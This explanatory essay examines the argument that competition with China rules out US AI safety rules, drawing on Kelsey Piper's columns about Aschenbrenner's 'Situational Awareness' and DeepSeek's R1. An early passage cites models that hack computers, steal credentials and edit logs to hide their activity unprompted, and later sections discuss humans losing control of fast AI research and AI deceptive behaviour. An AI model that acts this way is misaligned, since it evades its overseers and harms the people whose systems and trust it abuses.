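# Kelsey Piper on DeepSeek and the US–China AI Race Argument

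## Kelsey Piper and the argument that competition with China rules out AI safety rules

Kelsey Piper is an American journalist. She joined the news site Vox in September 2018, according to a biography on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with time and money. She wrote for Future Perfect, a Vox section inspired by that movement, and Vox's *Kelsey Piper* page listed artificial intelligence (AI) among her subjects, alongside vaccine development and factory farms. She is now a staff writer in Oakland for The Argument, a magazine that started in August 2025, and covers AI, tech, science and politics, according to its *The Team* page. Piper takes severe harm from AI seriously and wants to "regulate the people spending billions to build a machine god." Her concern is based on what AI systems already do and what their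 makers plan to do next. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, pointed to models that hack computers, steal credentials and edit logs to hide their activity, sometimes when no human has asked them to. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, still intend to hand most AI research to such systems, and Piper argued that there are too few people to watch them all.

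Many American investors, executives and officials answer proposals for AI safety regulation with the race argument, which holds that the United States should not slow or regulate AI for safety because China would then overtake it. Safety regulation here means legal duties on AI developers that aim to prevent severe harm, such as testing, reporting and security requirements. Piper's main columns on the subject are from June 2024, about an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and January 2025, about R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

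### Four premises and a conclusion

Few people who use the race argument set it out in full. Written out, it has four premises:

1. Powerful AI is near, and being first is decisive.
2. China is close behind.
3. Safety rules would cost the United States its lead.
4. China would not slow down in return.

These claims imply that the United States should not slow or regulate AI for safety. "Powerful AI" usually means either artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do nearly any intellectual task a person can, or superintelligence, which is far more capable than the best human experts in every field.

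The conclusion needs premises 2, 3 and 4 together. If the United States leads by L months, a safety rule delays American developers by d months, and China responds by delaying its own developers by r months, the United States stays ahead as long as d − r is less than L. Premise 2 makes L small, premise 3 makes d large, and premise 4 sets r at zero. Without any one of these premises, the United States can keep its lead. For example, if the lead is twelve months, a testing requirement that delays American developers by one month leaves a lead of eleven. If the lead is two months and the rule causes a six-month delay, the United States falls behind unless China delays its own developers by more than four months.

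Premise 1 determines how much those months matter. If AGI is decades away, or if coming second is tolerable, losing the lead is an ordinary disadvantage that a legislature can weigh against the accidents a rule would prevent. Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson, defend roughly this view in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), which calls an American lead worth having but "not qualitatively different from a lead in any other globally competitive industry."

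The word "decisive" also implies that coming second would be worse than whatever harm the safety rules would prevent, and the conclusion doesn't follow without that comparison. Someone who expects an uncontrolled superintelligence to be just as deadly if the United States builds it as if China does can accept every claim about timing and still want the rules. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth made the comparison openly in a passage that Arbel and Tokson quote, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Hegseth was ordering the military to adopt AI, a narrower matter than regulating private developers, but the race argument depends on the same ranking of risks.

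A more recent version of the argument starts instead from the need to slow down. The journalist Derek Thompson often hears it in conversations about AI safety: America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it cannot slow down unless China does, and China will not, so America cannot. Thompson (2026) published this version in *How China Thinks About AI* in September 2026, together with interviews with China specialists, partly because so many people in the industry had defended American strategy to him right after admitting that they were not experts on China.

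Thompson's third line is premise 4, and his second compresses premises 1, 2 and 3 into the word "can't." The first line, that the danger is real, has no counterpart in the race argument. People who reason this way would like to slow down but believe they can't. Their conclusion is also narrower, because it concerns only the pace of development, whereas the race argument extends to safety regulation in general. A duty to report accidents or lock down model files need not slow anyone by much, so getting from "we cannot pause" to "we cannot regulate" requires premise 3.

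Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, one of Thompson's interviewees, thought the two countries were in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both hold back. But he doubted that superintelligence would give China a "decisive strategic advantage," a national security term for a lead that decides the whole contest, and he said nuclear security specialists also find this hard to believe. His doubt bears on premise 1 and also on the dilemma, because each side has less reason to press on if there is less to gain from arriving first.

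### From rivalry with China to a case against regulation

American fears of an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon used these fears to argue against restrictions. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. His argument applied premise 3 to an ordinary consumer technology rather than to superintelligence.

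Transformer, an online publication about AI, is critical of the industry. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation has also funded think tanks that appear in the story, and The Nation (2025) reported that Moskovitz is an investor in Piper's magazine. The dated public statements that follow do not depend on Transformer's interpretation of anyone's motives.

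At first, officials who feared losing to China saw no contradiction between holding China back and regulating AI companies at home. In October 2022 the Biden administration introduced export controls, which limited sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. American firms owed part of their advantage to huge stocks of Nvidia's processors, and the controls aimed to keep China from getting such processors, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*. In the terms above, the administration was trying to make L larger. It also issued an executive order imposing basic safety reporting requirements on American AI companies.

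The investor Marc Andreessen drew the other conclusion in *Why AI Will Save the World*, a long essay published on June 6, 2023 on the site of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He spent most of it attacking the case for regulation, calling the idea that AI might decide to kill people "a profound category error" and warning that large companies would use safety rules to shut out competitors. Near the end, he wrote that the "single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance." According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, his remedy was for companies to build as fast and aggressively as they could, without government interference. He closed with "We win, they lose," Fortune (2023) reported.

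Andreessen argued that China saw AI as a tool of authoritarian control and meant to spread it around the world. That is a reason to care who leads, but he didn't support premises 2 and 3, since he gave no estimate of how far behind China was or how much time any particular rule would take. His opposition to safety rules didn't depend on those premises, because he had already dismissed most of the dangers the rules were for. China was an additional argument, and apparently an effective one in Washington. By July he was remarking that conversations there about AI policy go differently once someone brings up China, according to Mollman (2023). The following year his firm paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models before release. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI."

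On January 20, 2025, President Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order, and DeepSeek released R1. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*, described R1 as the first model to publicly match OpenAI's best reasoning model, a type of language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, took the release as proof that Trump had been right about the order. He stated premises 3 and 4 together when he said the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same."

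On January 21 Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers and the US military, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war" (Albergotti, 2025, *Scale AI CEO to Trump*). In the accompanying letter, which Scale AI posted in full, Wang asserted premise 2, saying that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 and no longer were. He asked for more federal spending on computing power and data, a review of regulations affecting the AI workforce, government agencies ready to use AI by 2027, and cheap energy. His fifth request was for safety "without stifling innovation," through rules specific to each sector and use, tests of the most advanced models, and standards for those tests from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Testing is one of the main instruments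 of safety regulation, and Wang evidently did not think it would make America lose. The letter is good evidence that the race had become a way to ask for government money, but it gives little support to the claim that executives who talked about a race rejected all safety rules.

Vice President JD Vance went further at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, as quoted in The Washington Times (2025). He said it would be won by building power plants and chip factories. Longer excerpts in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) include his warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it’s taking off." Neither remark depends on competition with China, and an official of any country could have made them about any young industry. Vance makes the link to China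 plainer in another statement that Arbel and Tokson quote, in which he worries that an American pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

By mid-2025 this was the administration's policy and a common theme in Congress. In May Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations." Industry groups made a similar argument for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In July the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race." Democrats also spoke of a race. In January Senator Chuck Schumer had told the Senate that people were calling DeepSeek's model AI's "Sputnik moment," a reference to the Soviet satellite of 1957. Liu and Widder (2026) use that comparison in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* to ask how real the race is.

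The argument returned in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. Leavy (2026) objected in an article titled *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. On September 15, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Qi (2026) reported his remarks, citing Reuters, in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Johnson's second claim does not follow from the first, since Congress could refuse a moratorium and still require tests. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also wanted to stay ahead of China, but he seemed to leave room for such requirements when he said AI labs should be accountable for what they create.

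### Three meanings of "race"

Part of the argument's appeal comes from the word "race," which combines the claims that companies compete, that governments compete, and that there is a finish line and the first to cross it wins. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Arbel and Tokson describe AI labs that change places on the leaderboards every month and customers who switch between models for price and convenience. But much of this rivalry is between American firms, and a law that binds them all equally leaves their relative positions unchanged. Competition gives each company a reason not to slow down alone, but that doesn't give the country a reason to leave them all unregulated. A firm that wants to be more careful might even welcome a rule that also restrains its rivals.

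Governments also compete, though perhaps for different goals. The United States has export controls, its Action Plan has the stated goal of global dominance, and the Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the Chinese government's main AI strategy, AI+, which focuses on using AI across industry. China's latest five-year plan refers only to exploring paths toward general AI.

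Chinese companies have more ambitious AI goals than their government's official plans. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting that shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is committed to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese firms take the goal more seriously than most people believe, and called himself an outlier for thinking so. Chinese laboratories may therefore be trying to build AGI while their government mainly wants better factories. That would not undermine premise 2, because a laboratory can be close behind without a state campaign. But it would make premise 4 harder to assume, because a government that does not see AGI as the main goal gives up less by agreeing to limits on it. Trump and Xi Jinping were due to continue talks on AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to Liu and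 Widder.

The claim that the race has a finish line is the most contested of the three, and premise 1 depends on it. Arbel and Tokson argue that, unlike the race to the Moon, military AI has no end point and is a continuing accumulation of capabilities that rivals copy. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. The release still showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. If China advances partly by copying, an American slowdown would also slow China somewhat, and r in the arithmetic above would be greater than zero even if Beijing agreed to nothing.

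Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads have lasted decades, as with stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but they attribute this to factories and know-how that are hard to copy. They think AI leaks more easily. Quick copying would shorten a lead, but even a short lead could be enough if the leader used it to do something irreversible. They reply that the only lasting victory would be to conquer or permanently disable the rival, which would itself be a catastrophe and might well fail, because many of China's nuclear weapons are not on networks that an AI could attack.

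The strongest argument that the AI race has a finish line is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems. The first country to reach this stage might gain a permanent lead. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent that. AI developers are more confident about recursive self-improvement. Piper quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote in September 2026 of a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into it.

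Piper treats that prospect as a reason for regulation. In her account of the companies' plans, research that would once have taken two years takes two weeks, and the people nominally in charge read summaries written by AI systems they are not sure they can trust. She thinks there would be plenty of time to adapt if models improved steadily, with noticeable but not shocking gains each year. In her view, progress fast enough to make a small lead decisive would also cause humans to lose control of AI development, including in the country that got there first.

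## Piper's assessment of Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a detailed case for premise 1, that powerful AI is near and being first is decisive, in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024. He had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Aschenbrenner (2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible," thought superintelligence could follow within about a year, and wanted the United States to get there before China. Piper responded in Vox a few days later. She thought he was too sure of the date but took the scenario seriously.

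### From computing power to a government project

Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of "effective compute." This is the amount of computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training method. A method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation counts as much as a tenfold increase in computation.

Aschenbrenner estimated that computation and efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. For computation he relied on figures from the research group Epoch AI. For efficiency he used nine years of results in image recognition and a less certain Epoch AI estimate for language models. By his count, effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. He expected it to grow by another 3 to 6 by the end of 2027,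 with 5 as his best guess. A gain of 5 orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold, would let a leading company train a model like GPT-4 in about a minute instead of three months.

He illustrated what these numbers meant by comparing models with people. GPT-2 was like a preschooler, GPT-3 like an elementary school student and GPT-4 like a smart high school student. Another jump of the same size would produce a model as capable as an expert with a PhD and able to do the work of an AI researcher.

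Aschenbrenner also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling," or removing obvious limits on how people can use a model. Examples include letting it reason step by step, giving it tools and having it work for longer. On SWE-Bench, a test of real software problems, GPT-4 solved about 2% of them on its own and between 14% and 23% inside an agent program called Devin. He thought that by 2027 AI would resemble a remote employee who can work on a project alone for weeks.

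The next step is the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research. Aschenbrenner assumed that tens of millions of AI chips would be available by 2027. Using 2024 prices, he calculated that they could produce about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) an hour. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, that output equals the thinking of almost 200 million people. Setting aside half the chips for experiments leaves about 100 million artificial researchers, compared with a few hundred human ones at a leading company.

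Aschenbrenner thought automated AI researchers could make a decade's progress in training methods, about five orders of magnitude, in a year. Research effort would grow roughly a millionfold, while the computing power needed for experiments would not. He agreed that this would slow the researchers down, but argued that his estimate requires only a tenfold speedup.

Aschenbrenner makes the case for beating China in a later chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*. His main analogy is the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's, even against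 a country with nuclear weapons. A lead of months might be enough. He thought China could compete by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing American research. He concluded that no startup could handle superintelligence and predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

### Piper's objections

Piper (2024) published her response, *Where AI Predictions Go Wrong*, on June 7. She first criticized the graph that matches effective compute with stages of human schooling, calling its human axis "completely invented." GPT-3 was much better than elementary school students at most academic tasks but much worse at picking up a new skill from a few examples, so no single age described it.

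Aschenbrenner had already conceded that such comparisons were "difficult and flawed," but his forecast depends on them. The compute trend shows that the next jump may be as large as the last one, and only the school analogy implies that it would reach the level of an expert researcher.

Piper also pointed out that nobody knows where an automated AI researcher belongs on the graph. She asked why Aschenbrenner had put it six orders of magnitude above GPT-4 and not five, seven or ten. (Six is the top of the range he gave for the end of 2027.)

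If the threshold lies N orders of magnitude above GPT-4 and effective compute grows by g orders of magnitude a year, AI reaches the threshold N/g years after the end of 2023, when Aschenbrenner's four-year forecast begins. His best guess is growth of five orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, so g is 1.25. The two long-term trends each add half an order of magnitude a year, which gives a g of 1.

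He also expected growth to become several times slower after the early 2030s, because companies cannot keep multiplying their spending. The last column of the table illustrates this, with growth falling to a quarter of its earlier rate after 2030.

| Orders of magnitude above GPT-4 | 1.25 a year | 1 a year | 1 a year, then 0.25 after 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2028 |
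| 6 | Autumn 2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2029 |
| 7 | Summer 2029 | End of 2030 | End of 2030 |
| 10 | End of 2031 | End of 2033 | End of 2042 |

While growth stays fast, each extra order of magnitude delays the date by only ten to twelve months. If the true threshold is between five and seven orders of magnitude, Aschenbrenner's date is wrong by at most three years, which matters little to a government deciding whether to prepare. The delay becomes long only if the threshold is so high that growth slows before reaching it. A threshold of four would instead bring the date forward to some time in 2027 at either rate.

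Piper raised a more serious problem for the forecast when she asked whether an automated researcher might require advances of a kind that did not happen between GPT-3 and GPT-4. If so, the threshold is not on the graph, and effective compute cannot be used to predict when it will be reached. She had more sympathy for the view of the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that AGI by 2027 was plausible "because we are too ignorant to rule it out."

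Piper thought the same ignorance weakened the skeptics' case. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, and Gary Marcus of New York University argued that larger models still reasoned badly and made things up, and they expected diminishing returns from further increases in size. Piper found their criticisms reasonable but their record poor. In six years of reporting on AI, she had often heard that language models would never manage some task, and then someone got a model to do it months or years later. Experts had once told her this about programming. She judged both sides "wildly overconfident."

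Aschenbrenner's text is more careful than that verdict suggests. He warned that his error bars were large and that progress could stall if companies ran out of training data. But he also wrote "We are on course for AGI by 2027," and Piper's criticism applies to that sentence. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, also argued that the essay's assumptions needed more scrutiny.

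Piper described a company that uses AI to automate its own research until a few people with vast numbers of AI assistants can pursue enormous projects too fast for much oversight. She called this "a real and scary possibility" that deserved a substantive policy response now, even if the people predicting it were too sure of themselves. She also wanted better ways to measure and predict what AI can do. She named no particular law, though testing and reporting requirements would produce some of the information she thought was missing.

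Piper mentions China in the column only in a parenthesis, saying that Aschenbrenner wants to push ahead "so that China doesn’t get there first." She does not argue against that conclusion or examine his military claims. She criticizes the first half of premise 1, that powerful AI is near, and leaves open whether being first would be decisive.

### What has happened since

Progress since 2024 has been closer to Aschenbrenner's forecast than to the skeptics' expectations. The best evidence comes from coding. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the coding tasks they can complete. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, considers this trend flawed but the best single piece of evidence for predicting when AI will automate coding. The group found that task length had kept growing rapidly and that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and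 popularity."

METR's scale measures performance on actual tasks, so it avoids the problem with Aschenbrenner's comparison to schoolchildren. It still does not show what length of task an AI must handle before it can replace a researcher.

Coding is also only part of AI research, which Aschenbrenner described as reading papers, coming up with ideas, running experiments to test them and interpreting the results. His intelligence explosion requires AI to do nearly all of this, because otherwise progress would be limited by how fast people could do the rest. Better coding agents make his timeline more credible, but coding skill alone isn't enough to automate research.

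Professional forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. In August 2021 they predicted how well AI would do by June 2022 on MATH, a set of problems from high school mathematics competitions. Within about a year the best score rose from about 5% to 50%. Aschenbrenner noted that this was far above even the upper end of their forecasts.

*How did Leopold do?*, a March 2026 EA Forum post that relied on Anthropic's model Claude for its analysis, named revenue as Aschenbrenner's clearest miss. He had predicted that AI revenue would reach $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the best figure at the time of the post was $60 billion. A commenter replied that an error of less than a factor of two was not that bad, especially since it was not yet April.

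Piper's feeling that people with short timelines were "overstating their case" has therefore held up poorly, at least as a guide to whether forecasts were too fast or too slow. Aschenbrenner's 2027 forecast may still be wrong, but an error of one or two years would be small compared with the errors of people who expected progress to stall. Her criticism of his reasoning is still sound, because nobody has shown that an automated researcher lies five or six orders of magnitude above GPT-4, and getting the date right would not show it either.

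Much of the progress also came from the later step that turns base models into reasoning models. Aschenbrenner's graph covers only the training of base models, but his essay described the later step in advance as part of what he called "unhobbling", so the essay was a better forecast than its most famous graph.

Piper became more critical of the skeptics. In December 2025, she reviewed other people's predictions for that year in *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* (Piper, 2025) and was struck by how badly those based on "vibes" had done. She thought that people who disliked AI tended to assume it was incompetent or useless, although whether someone likes AI is a separate question from whether it is capable or useful.

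She still preferred a wide range of outcomes to a single forecast. She discussed a chart, based on an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, showing income per person either rising about tenfold by 2034, falling to zero because humanity goes extinct, or continuing on its existing trend. She found the chart "almost comically unhelpful" but more honest than many other analyses.

### AI 2027

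In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario with a similar timeline. In the scenario, China falls behind for lack of computing power and gathers its AI chips at one site with about 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates coding in 2027. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-author's summary on Astral Codex Ten, China steals the company's model and an arms race follows.

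That May, Vox's *One chilling forecast of our AI future is getting wide attention* (2025) covered the forecast in the Future Perfect newsletter. Piper probably wrote the article, since the web address of a syndicated copy includes her name. It opens with a scenario in which the recent pace of progress continues for a few more years. A company then builds a model that specializes in training other models, pulls ahead of its competitors and releases AI that works much like an employee. Piper took the same mechanism seriously in 2024, and the continued trend is again a supposition, as it was then, rather than a prediction.

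The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, has since corrected its forecast in both directions. AI agents improved at coding faster than it expected. Kokotajlo had estimated that before AI could automate coding, it would need to complete tasks that take a human three years, 80% of the time. He lowered that to one year, so even specialists were still guessing at the threshold. But AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had predicted, according to a comment defending the forecast on the blog Second Thoughts. The commenter attributed the gap mainly to an overestimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, and thought the scenario had the rate of improvement since then about right. The size of this speed-up matters for premise 1, because a small lead becomes decisive only if AI research accelerates sharply.

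### From a short timeline to a race

Even if AGI arrives in 2027, it does not follow that the United States should race to build it. Aschenbrenner's military argument depends on turning a short lead in AI into a long lead in weapons. At a century of progress per decade, ten times the normal speed, a two-year lead equals 20 years of ordinary progress, about the advantage the coalition had over Iraq in 1991. A two-month lead equals only 20 months, too small an advantage for an army to expect to win in 100 hours.

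For leads of a few months, Aschenbrenner relied instead on the possibility that the first superintelligences could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking or threaten its leaders with drones. He introduced this idea with "perhaps," and his timeline provides no support for it.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a slightly better model would produce military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals, logistics and alliances also matter. Bauschard adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to make all of those unimportant, there is little reason to assume the United States would still control it.

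Aschenbrenner took that danger seriously. He wrote that reliably controlling AI much smarter than people is an unsolved problem and that failure "could easily be catastrophic." He was optimistic that researchers would solve it, but *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, argues that research on deceptive behavior by AI systems has weakened the grounds for that optimism. The earlier such AI arrives, the less time researchers have to solve the problem.

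People who accept a short timeline can therefore dread the race. *AI 2027* says of its scenario that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass," in a footnote quoted in *SE Gyges' response to AI-2027*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong.

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a lead partly so that it could slow down. He suggested that it might need to pause for six months during the intelligence explosion to make sure its systems were safe. A country with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead after that pause. If the lead were only two months, he expected the United States to race without caution, and he thought that even a narrow victory would probably be pyrrhic. He also demanded much stricter security at AI companies, which safety rules could require. Although he complained about "unreasonable regulation and delay," his essay supports some rules and opposes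 others.

His readers found a different reason in the essay to dismiss the regulation of AI companies. An EA Forum post, *Summary of Situational Awareness*, explains that much work on such regulation misses the point if the government is about to nationalize AGI research. This argument depends on the government taking over, whether or not safety rules would make the United States lose its lead. In late 2026 private companies still run the leading American projects, so regulating them is still the main way to govern what they build. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* also finds his forecasts about politics less convincing than those about computing and energy.

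## Piper's response to DeepSeek's R1

Aschenbrenner's military argument depended on how far ahead the United States was, and in January 2025 many Americans suddenly thought it was barely ahead. DeepSeek, which reportedly had 100 to 150 engineers and was an offshoot of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, had released R1 as an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run. R1 became the best-known evidence for premise 2, that China is close behind. Piper wrote two Vox columns on DeepSeek, about a week apart.

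### The reaction

Lovely writes in *DeepSeek Made It Even Harder for US AI Companies to Ever* that R1 was about 27 times cheaper than OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's chatbot app rose to first place on the iPhone App Store. On Monday, January 27, Nvidia's share price fell about 17%, erasing a record $600 billion of its market value.

Like Schumer, the columnist Fareed Zakaria compared DeepSeek to Sputnik. In *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, he called DeepSeek in some ways "a much bigger deal," because a private Chinese company had shown its strength cheaply in the most important technology of the future. Wheeler (2025), in *DeepSeek Not Good Reason Big Tech Become More Powerful*, predicted that some people would use DeepSeek as a reason to eliminate domestic oversight of AI. a16z's *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* came close to doing so. It argued that the Biden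 administration had "ended up just limiting America's lead" and praised Trump for throwing out Biden's executive orders on AI.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

Piper devoted her first column to the technical achievement. She summarized it a week later, writing that DeepSeek seemed to have taught its model to quickly work out the answer it would have given with plenty of time to think. She called this a key step in earlier machine learning breakthroughs, one that allows rapid and cheap improvement. Her description fits AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, well, but it fits only some of what DeepSeek did. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network learned to predict the move that a much longer search would choose.

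DeepSeek started with V3-Base, a model that had learned to predict text from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper, describes an experimental first version called R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained this way without showing it how to reason. For each question in mathematics, coding, science or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave each answer one reward for being correct and another for putting the reasoning between the right markers.

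The training method compares each answer with the other answers to the same question:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing about correctness from that question.

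R1-Zero went through 10,400 rounds of this, with 32 questions in each. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples, then repeated the reinforcement learning while also rewarding the model for staying in one language. Next it had the model write many solutions, kept the best, and trained on about 800,000 examples that included these solutions and other kinds of writing, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A final round of reinforcement learning aimed to make R1 more helpful and less harmful. R1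 scored 79.8% on the AIME, barely better than R1-Zero, so the later stages mostly made it more pleasant to use.

Piper's word "quickly" doesn't fit the main training step well. DeepSeek based the reward on checking the model's answers against known correct ones, and no slower model supplied answers to imitate. R1-Zero also took longer to answer as training went on. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, answer lengths and scores both jumped.

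Her description is more accurate if "lots of time" means many attempts. V3-Base could already produce some correct solutions among many wrong ones, and training made the model more likely to find one on the first try. Her description fits V3, the chatbot DeepSeek released in December 2024, better still. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that the company used one of its R1 models to improve V3's reasoning while keeping its answers reasonably short. This is called distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a larger or slower one. Piper referred to DeepSeek's "recent model releases," so she may have had V3 in mind as well.

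The method's simplicity matters for premise 2 because a company with a strong base model, hard questions with checkable answers, and enough chips could use it too. This helps explain why DeepSeek followed o1 so soon. Miles Brundage explained in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1* that latecomers usually pay much less than the first company because they can use tricks researchers have published in the meantime. The companies with the most computing power then use these savings in their next models.

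### What the "under $6 million" covers

Much of the alarm came from a report that DeepSeek had spent less than $6 million. The figure is for V3, and DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the hours its chips had run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a less capable version of the H100 made for the Chinese market.

| Stage of training V3 | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
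|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Training after that | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The first stage ran on 2,048 chips, so it took about 1,300 hours, or 54 days.

The number of chip hours is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict how much computation a model of V3's size should need, and got about 2.5 million chip hours. V3 was cheap for its quality, but the same formulas apply to it as to other models.

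However, the total excludes earlier research and the experiments DeepSeek ran to choose its design, as the company stated in the same paragraph. It also leaves out salaries and the reinforcement learning that produced R1. *Olmo 3* (2025) shows how much such a figure can omit. The model's American developers could also have given a single low price, $2.75 million, but they pointed out that it covered little more than applying their best recipe, which had taken many more runs to find.

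Renting chips is also much cheaper than buying them. According to unconfirmed news reports, DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, the 2,048 chips used to train V3 would cost about $41 million to buy, and they would be only 4% of the company's stock.

### "You're wrong about DeepSeek"

By January 31, 2025, when Vox published Piper's second column, *You're wrong about DeepSeek*, people who usually ignored AI were asking her about the company. She wanted to know why some AI advances reach the general public while only insiders notice equally impressive ones. She wrote that R1 was "a good model," but so were OpenAI's o1 and o3. R1 was fourth and Google's Gemini was first on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer.

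Piper compared R1 with ChatGPT. OpenAI had released GPT-3.5, the model underneath ChatGPT, several months before the chatbot, and anyone could try it for free on a site for experimenting with models. She tried it and was impressed, as were other people who followed AI closely, but virtually nobody else heard about it until ChatGPT made it famous.

Others agreed with her about R1's quality. *On DeepSeek’s r1* rated R1 slightly below o1 and further below o3, which OpenAI had announced but not yet released. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* called DeepSeek's work impressive but rejected the conclusion that China had caught up.

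Several good explanations for R1's fame have nothing to do with China's position. Platformer's *DeepSeek is also a design story* credited DeepSeek's decision to show users the chain of thought, the intermediate text that a reasoning model writes before its answer, whereas o1 hid its chain of thought. *The Rise of DeepSeek*, a two-minute podcast episode about Piper's column, attributes the same explanation to her and adds that she called for international cooperation on AI safety. The episode is a secondhand account and contains no quotations.

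Price also mattered. Zvi's *DeepSeek* quotes Ethan Mollick, a business professor, who did not consider R1 generally better than o1 or Claude. But R1 was free, and Mollick thought many users of free "mini" models were seeing for the first time what a reasoning model could do. They may have mistaken two years of industry-wide progress for a sudden leap by one Chinese company.

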